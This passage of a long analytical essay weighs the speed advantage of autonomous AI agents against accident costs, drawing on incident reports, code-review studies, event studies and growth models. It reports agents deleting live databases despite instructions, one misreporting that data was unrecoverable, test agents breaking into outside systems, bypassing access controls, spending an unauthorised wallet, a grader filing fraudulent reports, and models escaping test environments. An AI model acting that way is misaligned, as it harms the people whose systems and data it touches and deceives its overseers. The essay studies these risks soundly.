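If the agent had been allowed only to propose corrections for a person to apply, it would still have wasted money on calls, but it couldn't have disturbed transactions in live accounts. But $50,000 is a small sum for a global financial company, and one such accident doesn't show that the agent was a bad investment, even if the disruption cost more than the calls.

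### Replit and Amazon

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds programs from plain-language instructions. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Mitchell and colleagues cite the case as an example of what an agent's overseer has to catch. The agent had direct access to the live data. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which would have prevented the deletion without requiring anyone to approve the agent's actions.

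Amazon's best-known outage linked to an AI agent came in December 2025, when a service that customers use to track their cloud spending went down for 13 hours in part of China. The Financial Times later reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had chosen to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon denies that AI caused the outage. It blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. Afterwards it required a second person to review access to live systems.

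Amazon had an obvious interest in saying this, but the point is partly right, and it also applies to PocketOS and Replit. In all three cases, the agent needed very few commands to do the damage, so its access mattered more than its speed. A person with the same token could have deleted the PocketOS database just as fast. But most employees who found a stray token would ask someone before using it to delete anything.

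### Why incident counts don't give a rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products that protect companies from such damage, so it has a reason to look hard for cases. Even a neutral count, like the counts of trading accidents, would not give an accident rate, because nobody knows how many agents were at work or how many actions they took.

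Comparing agents that act alone with supervised ones also requires knowing how many of each are in use. If nine in ten agents acted without approval, they would account for about 169 of the 188 cases even if approval made no difference, so a count of 150 would be lower than expected. The comparison would have to allow for the kind of work too, because companies may require approval mainly where mistakes are expensive.

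Many accidents are probably never counted. The public knows about PocketOS because its founder wrote about it, while the financial company with the accounting agent remains anonymous. Railway customer johanstivenrengifo reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that the host's built-in agent had deleted a disk holding backups of a production database. The customer later marked the thread as solved without any public reply, so outsiders can't tell what happened or what it cost. Cases where a person refused a dangerous request are even less likely to become public, which hides the successes of human approval.

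Other reports overstate the damage. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (2026) complained about the same built-in agent. Railway's automated support replied that the customer's screenshots showed the deletion as discarded. If that is correct, the agent had only proposed the deletion and no data was lost. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records "significant data loss", but Railway later recovered all the data.

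Repetition in the press can also make one accident look like several. Churchill describes the same case from Mandiant's report as *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), and relied partly on that article. InfoQ discusses a $14,000 bill alongside runaway agents, but that case involved attackers, so it is weak evidence of what agents do when left alone.

### More code, but not more reverts

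Studies of programmers avoid some of these problems because they follow everyone in a group, not only those who had accidents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer doubled. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they join the shared program.

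The researchers also counted reverts, which undo earlier changes and so give a rough measure of mistakes. They estimate that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, a developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. As with trading errors, the result depends on the rate used, because mistakes became more common per month but slightly less common per change.

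On these figures, mistakes offset little of the gain in output. Suppose a developer used to make 100 changes a month, two of them reverts, and now makes 180, about 2.8 of them reverts. The 80 extra changes come with 0.8 more reverts, so each extra mistake would have to cost the company as much as 100 ordinary changes are worth to cancel the gain.

The company kept up with the extra code partly by replacing some human review with automated review, so people checked less of it. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month. If human review had been catching many serious mistakes, the share of reverts would probably have risen as people checked less of the code. It didn't rise, which counts against the claim that human checks avert most accidents.

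But the researchers warn that reverts miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. Developers may also have used AI for the safer changes, which would make it look more reliable than it is. Reverts also count only mistakes that someone noticed and could undo. If an agent had deleted this company's customer database, reverting a code change would not have brought the data back. Even 802 developers may work for years without an accident of that size, so the study can't show whether AI made one more likely.

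*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, a study of open-source projects, gives a less favourable picture. It reports that code from agents had more churn than code from people, meaning developers later rewrote or removed more of it. Programmers also rewrite code that works, so churn doesn't always indicate error. But the higher churn suggests that fast work leaves some extra work for later, which counting reverts would miss.

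### How much of the speed reaches users

Autonomous agents may give their users a smaller advantage than the amount of new code suggests, which would leave less for accidents to offset. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared the output of those who took up AI tools with that of similar developers. Tools that complete code as a person types raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40 percent. The increase reached 140 percent with the addition of interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents. Releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

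They attribute this to a bottleneck in human work, since someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. In the standard formula with that elasticity, if both kinds of effort count equally, multiplying AI effort by 2.8 raises output by about 24 percent. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 percent, a limit similar to the one in Amdahl's law.

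A company that keeps people in charge of releases therefore gives up less than one might expect from the 180 percent figure, because its rivals still need people for much of the same work. But those rivals want to remove people from more of the process because, once human effort limits output, cutting a human step helps more than making the agent faster. Companies that safely cut several of these steps could build a much larger lead than the developers in this study had.

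Neither study ran the most direct test, which would be to give agents the same tasks with and without approval and compare the damage. A 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone addressed a related question by pooling 106 experiments on people and AI working together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better. Most of the experiments measured ordinary accuracy, not rare disasters, but they show that adding a person to a capable system doesn't automatically make it more reliable.

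### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

A second check can be well worth having even if it is unreliable, and it is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) illustrates this with an example from laboratory safety. If a researcher spots 80 percent of hazards and an AI system independently spots 70 percent, together they miss only 6 percent. If the researcher is tired and spots only half, together they miss 15 percent.

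The calculation depends on the word "independently". Radpour has in mind an AI system that warns a person who is also looking for hazards. A person approving an agent's action usually sees the agent's proposal first, along with a confident explanation of why it is right. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula from research on software reliability to show why this matters:

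chance that an error gets through = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the reviewer tends to miss errors in the same situations where the agent makes them. Suppose that 1 percent of an agent's proposed actions are harmful and that a reviewer misses 20 percent of errors planted at random. If the reviewer missed the agent's real errors at the same rate, 0.2 percent of all proposed actions would be harmful and get through. But an agent's real errors often look reasonable. If the reviewer misses 80 percent of them, 0.8 percent get through, four times as many. Better reviewers would help less than expected if they found the same errors convincing.

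Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A related tendency, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with a machine if they see its answer before forming their own. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI system doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because systems trained on similar data tend to miss similar errors. This gives some reason to doubt the automated review at the company that doubled its output.

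### Approving by habit

Users who face one permission request after another also stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem that Mitchell and colleagues describe as "approval fatigue" in their August 2026 paper. They trace the underlying idea to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described the same loss of skill and awareness that Hawley found among Patriot crews. Even experienced developers take shortcuts with coding agents, such as trusting an agent to follow its stated plan or assuming that code is right because it passes its tests.

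They also suggest that this could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training may reward agents for producing confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it. This is a prediction, and much of their evidence on fatigue comes from other kinds of automation and from users' accounts of their own experience. They give no figure for how many dangerous requests people approve.

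Companies that track only whether code gets reviewed can miss a decline in how thoroughly people check it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared code reviews up to June 2026 with those of early 2024, before agents were common. Among changes without detectable AI use, the share that got a formal review from another person stayed at about 80 percent. But the number of review comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46 percent of its earlier level for those changes, and to 36 percent for changes made with AI.

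Reviewers probably commented less because they had more code to read in the same number of hours. Comments also fell sharply on changes with no sign of AI, which suggests that reviewers were short of time. The code may instead have improved or contained more routine lines, so the drop doesn't prove that reviewers became careless. A similar shortage of review time could affect any actor that has people check its agents' work, if the agents produce more each year while the staff stays the same size.

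One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge results from search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan. That difference seems real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the harder task. A company could find out by planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many its reviewers catch, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. If reviewers approved 40 of 100 planted errors, the company would know that its check stops about 60 percent of errors like those, and could weigh that against the delay the check causes.

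### Saving approval for what can't be undone

In principle, companies can remedy habitual approval fairly simply by letting agents take reversible steps alone and requiring a person's approval only for irreversible ones. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this in the form of limits on what an agent may do alone, combined with explicit checks before consequential actions. A company that did this would still be a human-checked actor.

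Requiring approval only for actions that can't be undone could give reviewers time to consider each request carefully. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an agent makes 200 requests a day and that one in 10,000 would cause a disaster. A reviewer who checks them all sees a dangerous request once every 50 working days. Spending five minutes on each request would take almost 17 hours a day, so the reviewer has to skim. Now suppose that only two of the 200 requests can't be undone, and that the dangerous ones are always among these. Spending five minutes on each of the two would take ten minutes a day, and one in 100 would be dangerous, which is still rare but common enough that careful reading wouldn't seem pointless.

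Ghanem proposes deciding where people are needed by asking how serious an action's consequences are, whether anyone can reverse them, how quickly the action must happen, whether a machine can verify the result, and whether an attacker might interfere. Companies have yet to prove this framework in practice, but it explains why the same approval rule shouldn't apply to every action. A person doesn't need to approve a test that a program can check in a second, but probably does need to approve the deletion of a customer database.

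According to its documentation, Railway now blocks AI agents from running the command that deletes files from a volume, so a human must run it. Railway's built-in agent must also list destructive changes for the user to review before they take effect. If the support reply to danniel-porto was accurate, this list saved that customer's database.

The remedy depends on knowing which actions are irreversible, which can be hard to tell. Such a rule would not have required approval for any single call by the accounting agent, because each cost about $3. The harm came from the total, so a spending ceiling would have worked better. Nobody can reliably take back confidential data once an outsider has it, though copying files also looks harmless. In a security test that Pogorelec describes, testers persuaded a company's assistant to copy internal code to a GitHub account they controlled. The company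 had approved GitHub, so the copying passed as ordinary work.

A check can also be in the wrong place. Railway's confirmation step and delay covered deletions made through its website but not through its API. PocketOS had given the agent written rules, but nothing enforced them. A company has to put the check on the system that carries out the deletion, so that it applies however the command arrives.

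Fast companies can adopt such safeguards too, as Knight could have done. A rival whose agents write and test code all night loses little speed by asking a person about two deletions in the morning. It may not even need to ask, because Railway now holds deletions for 48 hours, so customers whose agents act entirely alone have as long to undo one as customers who approve every step.

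## When does one actor's accident help its competitors?

An accident can send an actor's customers to its competitors, as Knight Capital's did for a few weeks, but it can also make customers, lenders and regulators wary of the whole industry. Economists call competitors' gains the competitive effect and their losses the contagion effect. Both often happen together, so a competitor benefits only if the customers it wins are worth more than the trust it loses. A human-checked actor therefore needs people to see it as a safer alternative to the rival that failed, because it may lose as well if they see it as another company using the same risky machines.

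### Measuring the effects with share prices

Sales figures arrive slowly and change for many reasons, so economists often look at competitors' share prices, which move as soon as investors change their minds about future profits. An event study estimates how a share would have moved without the accident and treats the rest of its movement as the accident's effect. A common version assumes that the share would have followed the market as it did before:

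expected return = α + β × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Here β is how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is its average return when the market doesn't move. If α is zero and β is 1.2, the share should rise 1.2 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent. If it falls 0.8 percent instead, its abnormal return is −2 percent. Other news about the company could explain a single fall like this, so researchers average over many companies or many accidents.

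The names of the two effects come from *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (Lang and Stulz, 1992), a study of American bankruptcies between 1970 and 1989. For each bankruptcy, Lang and Stulz measured the abnormal return on the company's competitors as a group, giving larger competitors more weight. Competitors lost 1 percent of their value on average, or $100 million for a group worth $10 billion. The loss was larger in industries with heavy debts, and in those where competitors' shares usually moved with the bankrupt company's. But competitors gained in industries with few companies and little debt.

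Air crashes resemble the accidents of autonomous systems more closely, because a crash can raise doubts about one airline and about flying in general. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, separated these reactions by measuring how far each other airline's market overlapped with that of the airline that had crashed. They then fitted a line through the airlines' abnormal returns:

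abnormal return = a + b × overlap

If a crash makes passengers afraid to fly, every airline suffers and *a* is negative. If passengers switch airlines, those that share the most routes with the airline that crashed gain the most and *b* is positive. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a* is −1 percent and *b* is 4 percent. An airline that shares no routes with the one that crashed loses 1 percent of its value, one that shares a quarter of them breaks even, and one that shares half gains 1 percent. A study that reported only the average could find no effect, even though some airlines gained and others lost.

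One company's failure can also hurt competitors that had no part in it. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cut their emissions only during tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann et al., 2023) estimates that the scandal reduced American sales of the other German makes, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, by about 76,000 cars over the following year, or roughly $3.7 billion in revenue. Some buyers switched from Volkswagen to these makes, but the damage to the reputation of German engineering outweighed this. An article about the research in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, advises companies that have long shared a reputation to plan for one of them ruining it.

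Avoiding nuclear power protected American utilities' shareholders after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but it didn't earn them anything. *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster* (2012) recounts a study by Hill and Schneeweis of the utilities' monthly share returns. Nuclear utilities had significant negative abnormal returns in the month of the accident and the month after, while non-nuclear utilities' losses were too small to distinguish from chance. A later study by Barrett, Heuson and Kolb found that investors demanded a higher risk premium on all American electric utilities' bonds, so avoiding nuclear power didn't fully protect a utility's borrowing.

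Estimates from a single accident are less certain than they look. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* warns that an earlier study of the accident used a common method of adding up abnormal returns that can mislead. One difficulty is that all the utilities' shares were reacting to the same news in the same weeks, so 50 utilities provide much less information than 50 separate accidents would. The airline and bankruptcy studies avoid much of this problem because their events happened on different dates over about two decades.

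### Why some rivals gain and others lose

An accident helps competitors only if customers can switch to them. In 1979 an American household usually had one electricity company and couldn't leave it for one that burned coal, which probably explains why non-nuclear utilities didn't gain. Airline passengers can often choose another carrier on the same route. Cheng and McDonald's *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements* found that airlines' shares rose abnormally when another airline went bankrupt, while railroads' shares fell when another railroad went bankrupt. The paper attributes the difference to the structure of the two markets.

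An accident can hurt competitors that customers see as similar, even if those competitors don't share its cause. BMW did not share Volkswagen's software, but it was also German and made diesel cars. A company whose agents need approval for every payment may use the same language model as one whose agents pay invoices without approval, so a nervous customer might treat the two companies alike.

Rivals also need enough spare capacity to serve the customers who leave. This fits Lang and Stulz's finding about debt, because a company with little debt can more easily borrow to expand. But according to *Industry contagion in loan spreads*, companies pay higher interest on loans agreed in the two years around a competitor's bankruptcy, although the increase is smaller in industries with few companies. Getco could invest in Knight's rescue because it had money ready. Expanding is also harder for a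 human-checked actor, because each new customer brings more actions for people to approve, while a rival whose software works alone can take on the same customer by renting more computers.

New rules after an accident can help or hurt a competitor, depending on whom they cover. Bowen, Castanias and Daley's *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* reports that regulators tightened safety rules after the accident and companies cancelled several planned nuclear plants. The new rules burdened every nuclear operator, careful or not. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany's government ordered its oldest reactors to shut down within days. *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster* found that shares in German alternative energy companies had positive abnormal returns at the time, while the American companies in the study, whose government had ordered no such closures, showed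 no clear effect. A rule that restricts one technology can therefore help its alternatives more than the accident itself does.

Most accidents may be too small to help competitors much. *Effects of advertising and R&D on spillovers from a rival's bankruptcy* (2023) collects earlier estimates showing that a company's own shares fall by an average of more than 20 percent after a bankruptcy, but only 0.3 to 0.8 percent after product recalls and data breaches. Investors evidently expect few customers to leave after a typical recall or breach, which leaves rivals little to win. On this evidence, a slower actor would benefit mainly from the rare accident that cripples its rival, and most of the AI agent failures of 2025 and 2026 were far less severe.

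### Cruise's collapse and Waymo's growth

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is the clearest example of a competitor gaining from an autonomous system's accident. In August 2023 California's regulators allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath the car. She survived with serious injuries.

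Cruise's handling of the aftermath harmed the company as much as the collision did. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits, saying among other things that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. The department also said that Cruise had not at first shown it the video of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December. It later admitted to submitting a false report about the crash to a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 fine.

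General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The collision may only have hastened the end of a business that was already losing billions, but it put Cruise out of service for most of a year in which Waymo grew quickly.

Waymo went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 150,000 by late October, counting all its cities. Few of the added rides can have come from Cruise, because regulators had limited it to 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night in San Francisco after an earlier collision with a fire engine. Waymo's main gain was probably that people who wanted a driverless taxi had no alternative. It might have overtaken Cruise anyway, since its cars and software didn't depend on the accident.

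Human-driven services don't seem to have gained. The data company YipitData estimated that in August 2023 Uber had 66 percent of ride-hailing trips in Waymo's part of San Francisco and Lyft had 34 percent. By November 2024 Uber had 55 percent, and Lyft and Waymo had 22 percent each. If the market grew, Uber's and Lyft's trips may have fallen less than their shares did. But a passenger frightened by Cruise could have switched to either service within seconds, and both had plenty of drivers. If accidents helped human-checked actors much, the effect should have been visible here.

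Some of the distrust of Cruise may have spread to Waymo. In February 2024, California's regulators put Waymo's request to expand on hold for further review, and a crowd in San Francisco burned a Waymo car. Neither event was necessarily a reaction to Cruise, and neither stopped Waymo for long. The regulators approved the expansion on 1 March. They had also helped Waymo by suspending only Cruise's permits, which signaled to the public that the two companies were different.

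Waymo had also expanded more gradually than Cruise wanted to. The case therefore supports a narrower claim about slower actors, that a company gains by testing longer before it lets its machines act alone. It doesn't support having a person approve each action, because Waymo's cars drive themselves, and its remote staff can send guidance when a car signals for it but don't steer the car.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

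OpenAI had many more incidents than Cruise but has so far lost much less. On 21 July 2026 it disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that this had no effect on its own customers' data or service, and that the agents had been running without the safeguards in its products. OpenAI's customers therefore had no loss to drive them away, whereas Cruise's passengers could imagine being hit by one of its cars.

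More cases emerged over the following months, and by 16 October OpenAI had published 19, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found and that nobody had authorised it to use. An automated grader, which scores other models' work, tried to submit fraudulent reports on its findings.

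The most politically damaging incident was in Australia. Early on 19 June, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia, the responsible agency, until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

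An accident can't send customers to a rival until someone discovers it. Twelve weeks passed between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email, and competitors could gain nothing from the breach during that time. Waymo didn't face this delay because Cruise's collision happened on a public street.

Once its investigation began, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to examine 50 petabytes of records, according to Kitson's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (2026). A year at that rate would cost about $183 million, two-fifths of what Knight lost in 45 minutes, and OpenAI is a far larger company than Knight was. OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

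The lost time may have hurt OpenAI more than the investigation did. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. The company also stopped models from using the live internet during training and evaluation. The accidents slowed a fast actor, as happened with the Patriot batteries after their second shootdown.

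The companies best placed to win OpenAI's customers could not easily present themselves as the safe choice, because they had had accidents of their own. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, disclosed on 30 July that three of its Claude models had left a test environment and entered the live systems of three organisations. It then paused some training, as OpenAI had, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. One of Google's Gemini models had got into three companies' systems in May, according to Cross (2026) in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily*.

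### Did OpenAI's customers leave?

The available figures show no sign of customers leaving OpenAI because of the incidents. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, presents data from Ramp, which provides company credit cards and tracks what its American business customers buy. In Ramp's data, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in May, by 41 percent of businesses to 39, and led by about 44 to 40 in July. Anthropic took the lead two months before the Hugging Face disclosure, and OpenAI grew faster than Anthropic in the weeks after the disclosure.

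Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed this to the quality of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and to disappointment with the price and data storage rules of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family made the unauthorised payment from the cryptocurrency wallet, but customers could not have known this in August, because OpenAI did not discover it until September.

A survey from August supports the same conclusion. *OpenAI vs. Anthropic* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 53 of 162 large organisations named OpenAI as their main platform for running agents, while 39 named Google and 18 named Anthropic. The sample is small and, like Ramp's summer figures, predates the news from Australia. Customers may have reacted in the autumn, or may do so when their contracts end.

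Businesses also did not turn away from AI in general. Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that Ramp's customers spent 1.65 percent more on AI in October than in September, a new peak. More than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Spending might have grown faster without the incidents, so this doesn't rule out contagion, but any contagion was too weak to reverse the growth.

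OpenAI also stayed near the front technically despite two pauses in training. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked its new GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic had had the same kind of accidents.

Contagion is easiest to see in regulation. On 10 November, after OpenAI's Medicare breach, the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke mandatory safety rules, refused independent checks or were slow to report incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports that an official review suggested a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The prime minister had called the breach's direct implications minor, yet the proposed rules would cover all AI companies. The Straits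 Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reports that the laws are expected to start in 2027 and may also tighten oversight of data centres.

Such rules make a careful competitor pay for the same independent checks as everyone else, which is hardest on a small company. But only the companies responsible for breaches and late reports would pay penalties for them. The more the burden of the rules depends on each company's own conduct, the more a company with few accidents gains relative to its rivals.

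### Can a slower actor stand out?

A supplier of human-checked AI agents would find it hard to advertise the checking as special, because most customers already check agents themselves. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' use of AI follows the working week and falls sharply at weekends, which would be odd if agents mostly worked around the clock without direction. This evidence is indirect, since agents can also act without approval on weekdays. Still, it suggests that most companies buying from OpenAI supervise its agents in some way.

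These customers can also become more careful without changing supplier. A passenger who distrusts Cruise has to take another company's car, but a company that distrusts its coding agent can require approval for deletions or remove the agent's access to live data. The company then works more slowly and perhaps more safely, and its supplier's rivals gain nothing.

Outsiders also have trouble telling a good check from a bad one, as they did with the poorly trained Patriot crews. When a supplier says "a person approves every action", that approval may be a real safeguard or a formality. Customers who can't tell which have little reason to pay more, so a company with a real safeguard earns no more than one with a formality.

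Waymo dealt with this problem by publishing results. In December 2024, it and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving with claims against human drivers. They reported 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. Waymo had an obvious interest in the outcome, but a city or a passenger can compare claims per mile. Suppliers of AI agents have no equivalent measure, because nobody publishes how many actions the agents take.

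A supplier that has humans check its work could start with a smaller measurement, by having an outsider run the planted-error test that Mitchell and colleagues suggest and publishing the result. If its checkers caught 90 percent of the planted errors and a rival's automated check caught 60 percent, customers handling payments or medical records might pay more for human checking. But the test could also hurt the supplier, because a fast rival whose software caught 95 percent would be ahead on both safety and speed.

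## Can occasional accidents cancel a speed advantage?

Accidents can cancel a speed advantage only if they are very large or very frequent compared with what the fast actor gains between them. The slower actor's chances improve in a long contest and in a market that has stopped growing. They get worse with every additional fast rival, because only one of them has to avoid disaster to stay ahead.

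### The break-even accident rate

Suppose that an actor's resources, such as money or computing power, grow at a steady rate g, and that each accident destroys a fraction L of them. Accidents happen at random, λ times a year on average. After T years and n accidents, the actor has:

resources = starting resources × e^(gT) × (1 − L)^n

Taking the logarithm of the growth and dividing by T gives the average growth rate. Over many years n/T settles near λ, so:

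long-run growth = g + λ ln(1 − L)

The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the second term is the reduction due to accidents. The same term appears in ecologists' models of populations that suffer random catastrophes. Schlomann (2017), in *Stationary moments, diffusion limits, and extinction times for logistic growth*, describes it as the correction to the populations' long-run growth rate.

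The slower actor makes mistakes too, so each actor has its own g, λ and L. They grow equally fast in the long run when the fast actor's accident rate is:

λ_fast = [g_fast − g_slow − λ_slow ln(1 − L_slow)] ÷ [−ln(1 − L_fast)]

In an invented example, the fast actor grows by 30 percent a year, and the slow one grows by 10 percent and has no accidents. (These rates compound continuously, so 30 percent becomes about 35 percent over a year.) If each accident destroys half the fast actor's resources, the break-even rate is 0.2 ÷ 0.693 accidents a year, or about one every 3.5 years. The table gives the break-even interval for other losses and for a smaller speed advantage.

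| Resources lost in each accident | Fast actor grows 20 points faster | Fast actor grows 5 points faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 days | 10 weeks |
| 10% | 6 months | 2 years |
| 50% | 3.5 years | 14 years |
| 90% | 11.5 years | 46 years |
| 99% | 23 years | 92 years |

Larger losses are disproportionately harder to recover from. An actor that loses half its resources must double what remains to recover, while one that loses 90 percent must grow tenfold. Small losses hardly matter. The accounting agent's $50,000 loop must have cost a global financial company far less than 1 percent of its resources. Such accidents would have to happen much more often than every 18 days to cancel a 20-point advantage.

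The break-even interval gets shorter if the slow actor also has accidents. If the slow actor loses half its resources once every ten years, the fast actor breaks even when it loses half of its own every 2.6 years. Human checks may stop only some accidents. Suppose both actors would have accidents equally often without checks, and the slow actor's reviewers stop 60 percent of its accidents. The fast actor then breaks even when it loses half its resources every 2.1 years.

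Investors might prefer fast companies even at the break-even rate, where accidents cancel the typical company's advantage. Long-run growth describes a typical company, but the average across many companies grows at g − λL, which is higher. With losses of 90 percent every 11.5 years, that average grows about 22 percent a year, because a few companies go a long time without an accident and become huge. Someone who can buy shares in a hundred fast companies would choose them over slow ones growing at 10 percent.

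### Knight's loss in years of profit

Knight Capital's profits were too steady for a model of compound growth. Knight Capital Group reported a net profit of $115.2 million for 2011, its sixth year in a row of earnings near $1 a share. For a company like this, a simpler calculation works better:

break-even interval = loss per accident ÷ extra yearly profit from speed

Knight's loss of just over $460 million equaled four years of profit at the 2011 rate. This comparison somewhat overstates the damage because the loss is before tax and the profit is after it. If a slower version of Knight would have made no profit, the real one could have afforded such an accident every four years. If the slower version would have made half the real one's profit, a hypothetical figure, the interval rises to eight years.

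Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K Annual Report* (2012) lists about 99 million shares, so the loss came to roughly $4.65 a share. The accident therefore erased most of what Knight had earned in six years. The same report values the shares held by outside investors at $912.8 million in mid-2011. The whole company was worth more than that, so Knight lost somewhat less than half its value. In the table, an accident of that size cancels a 20-point growth advantage only if it happens about every three years.

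A slower actor does better in a market where growth has a ceiling. In Schlomann's model, a population grows quickly while small and levels off near a maximum size. Its average size over the long run is:

average size = ceiling × [1 + (λ ÷ g) ln(1 − L)]

A fast actor that grows at 30 percent a year when small and loses half its resources every ten years would average 77 percent of its ceiling. A slow actor with the same ceiling and no accidents would eventually reach it and stay there, so it would end up larger on average no matter how rare the fast actor's accidents were. But Schlomann models a single species with its own ceiling, which leaves out competition for the same food. In a shared market, the fast actor would probably get most of the customers first, and the slow actor would have to win them while the fast one recovered. The slow actor might have enough time, since even at 30 percent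 the fast one needs about seven years to grow from half the ceiling back to 90 percent of it.

### Ruin and the length of the contest

The growth formula breaks down when an accident destroys everything. L is then 1, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any risk of ruin outweighs any growth rate. That is correct for a contest that lasts forever, because ruin eventually becomes certain. For a contest that ends after T years, the useful number is the chance of surviving until then:

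chance of survival = e^(−λT)

If an actor faces ruin once every 20 years on average (an invented rate), it has a 95 percent chance of surviving one year, 78 percent for five years and 37 percent for 20. A slower rival would have to wait almost 14 years for an even chance of seeing it collapse. If the contest lasts only three years and the winner keeps the prize, the fast actor would have to face ruin about once every four years to give the slower one even odds.

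Short contests also favour the faster actor when accidents are survivable. At the break-even rate for 90 percent losses, the fast actor has a 65 percent chance of avoiding accidents for the first five years. If the two started at the same size, it would then be 2.7 times as large as its rival, and could use that size to buy the rival or set the terms of the market.

The size and frequency of losses also matter. Schlomann found that, for the same average population size, the expected time to extinction was orders of magnitude longer with small, continuous fluctuations than with rare, large catastrophes. Companies also need a minimum size to continue, so a firm that often loses a little may be much safer than one with the same long-run growth that occasionally loses almost everything.

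Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, describe a race between AI teams that either follow safety precautions or skip them. Unsafe teams work s times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a personal setback and lose everything they have earned. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy pays better. In a short race, where the final prize is worth far more than any income along the way, Han and colleagues find two thresholds:

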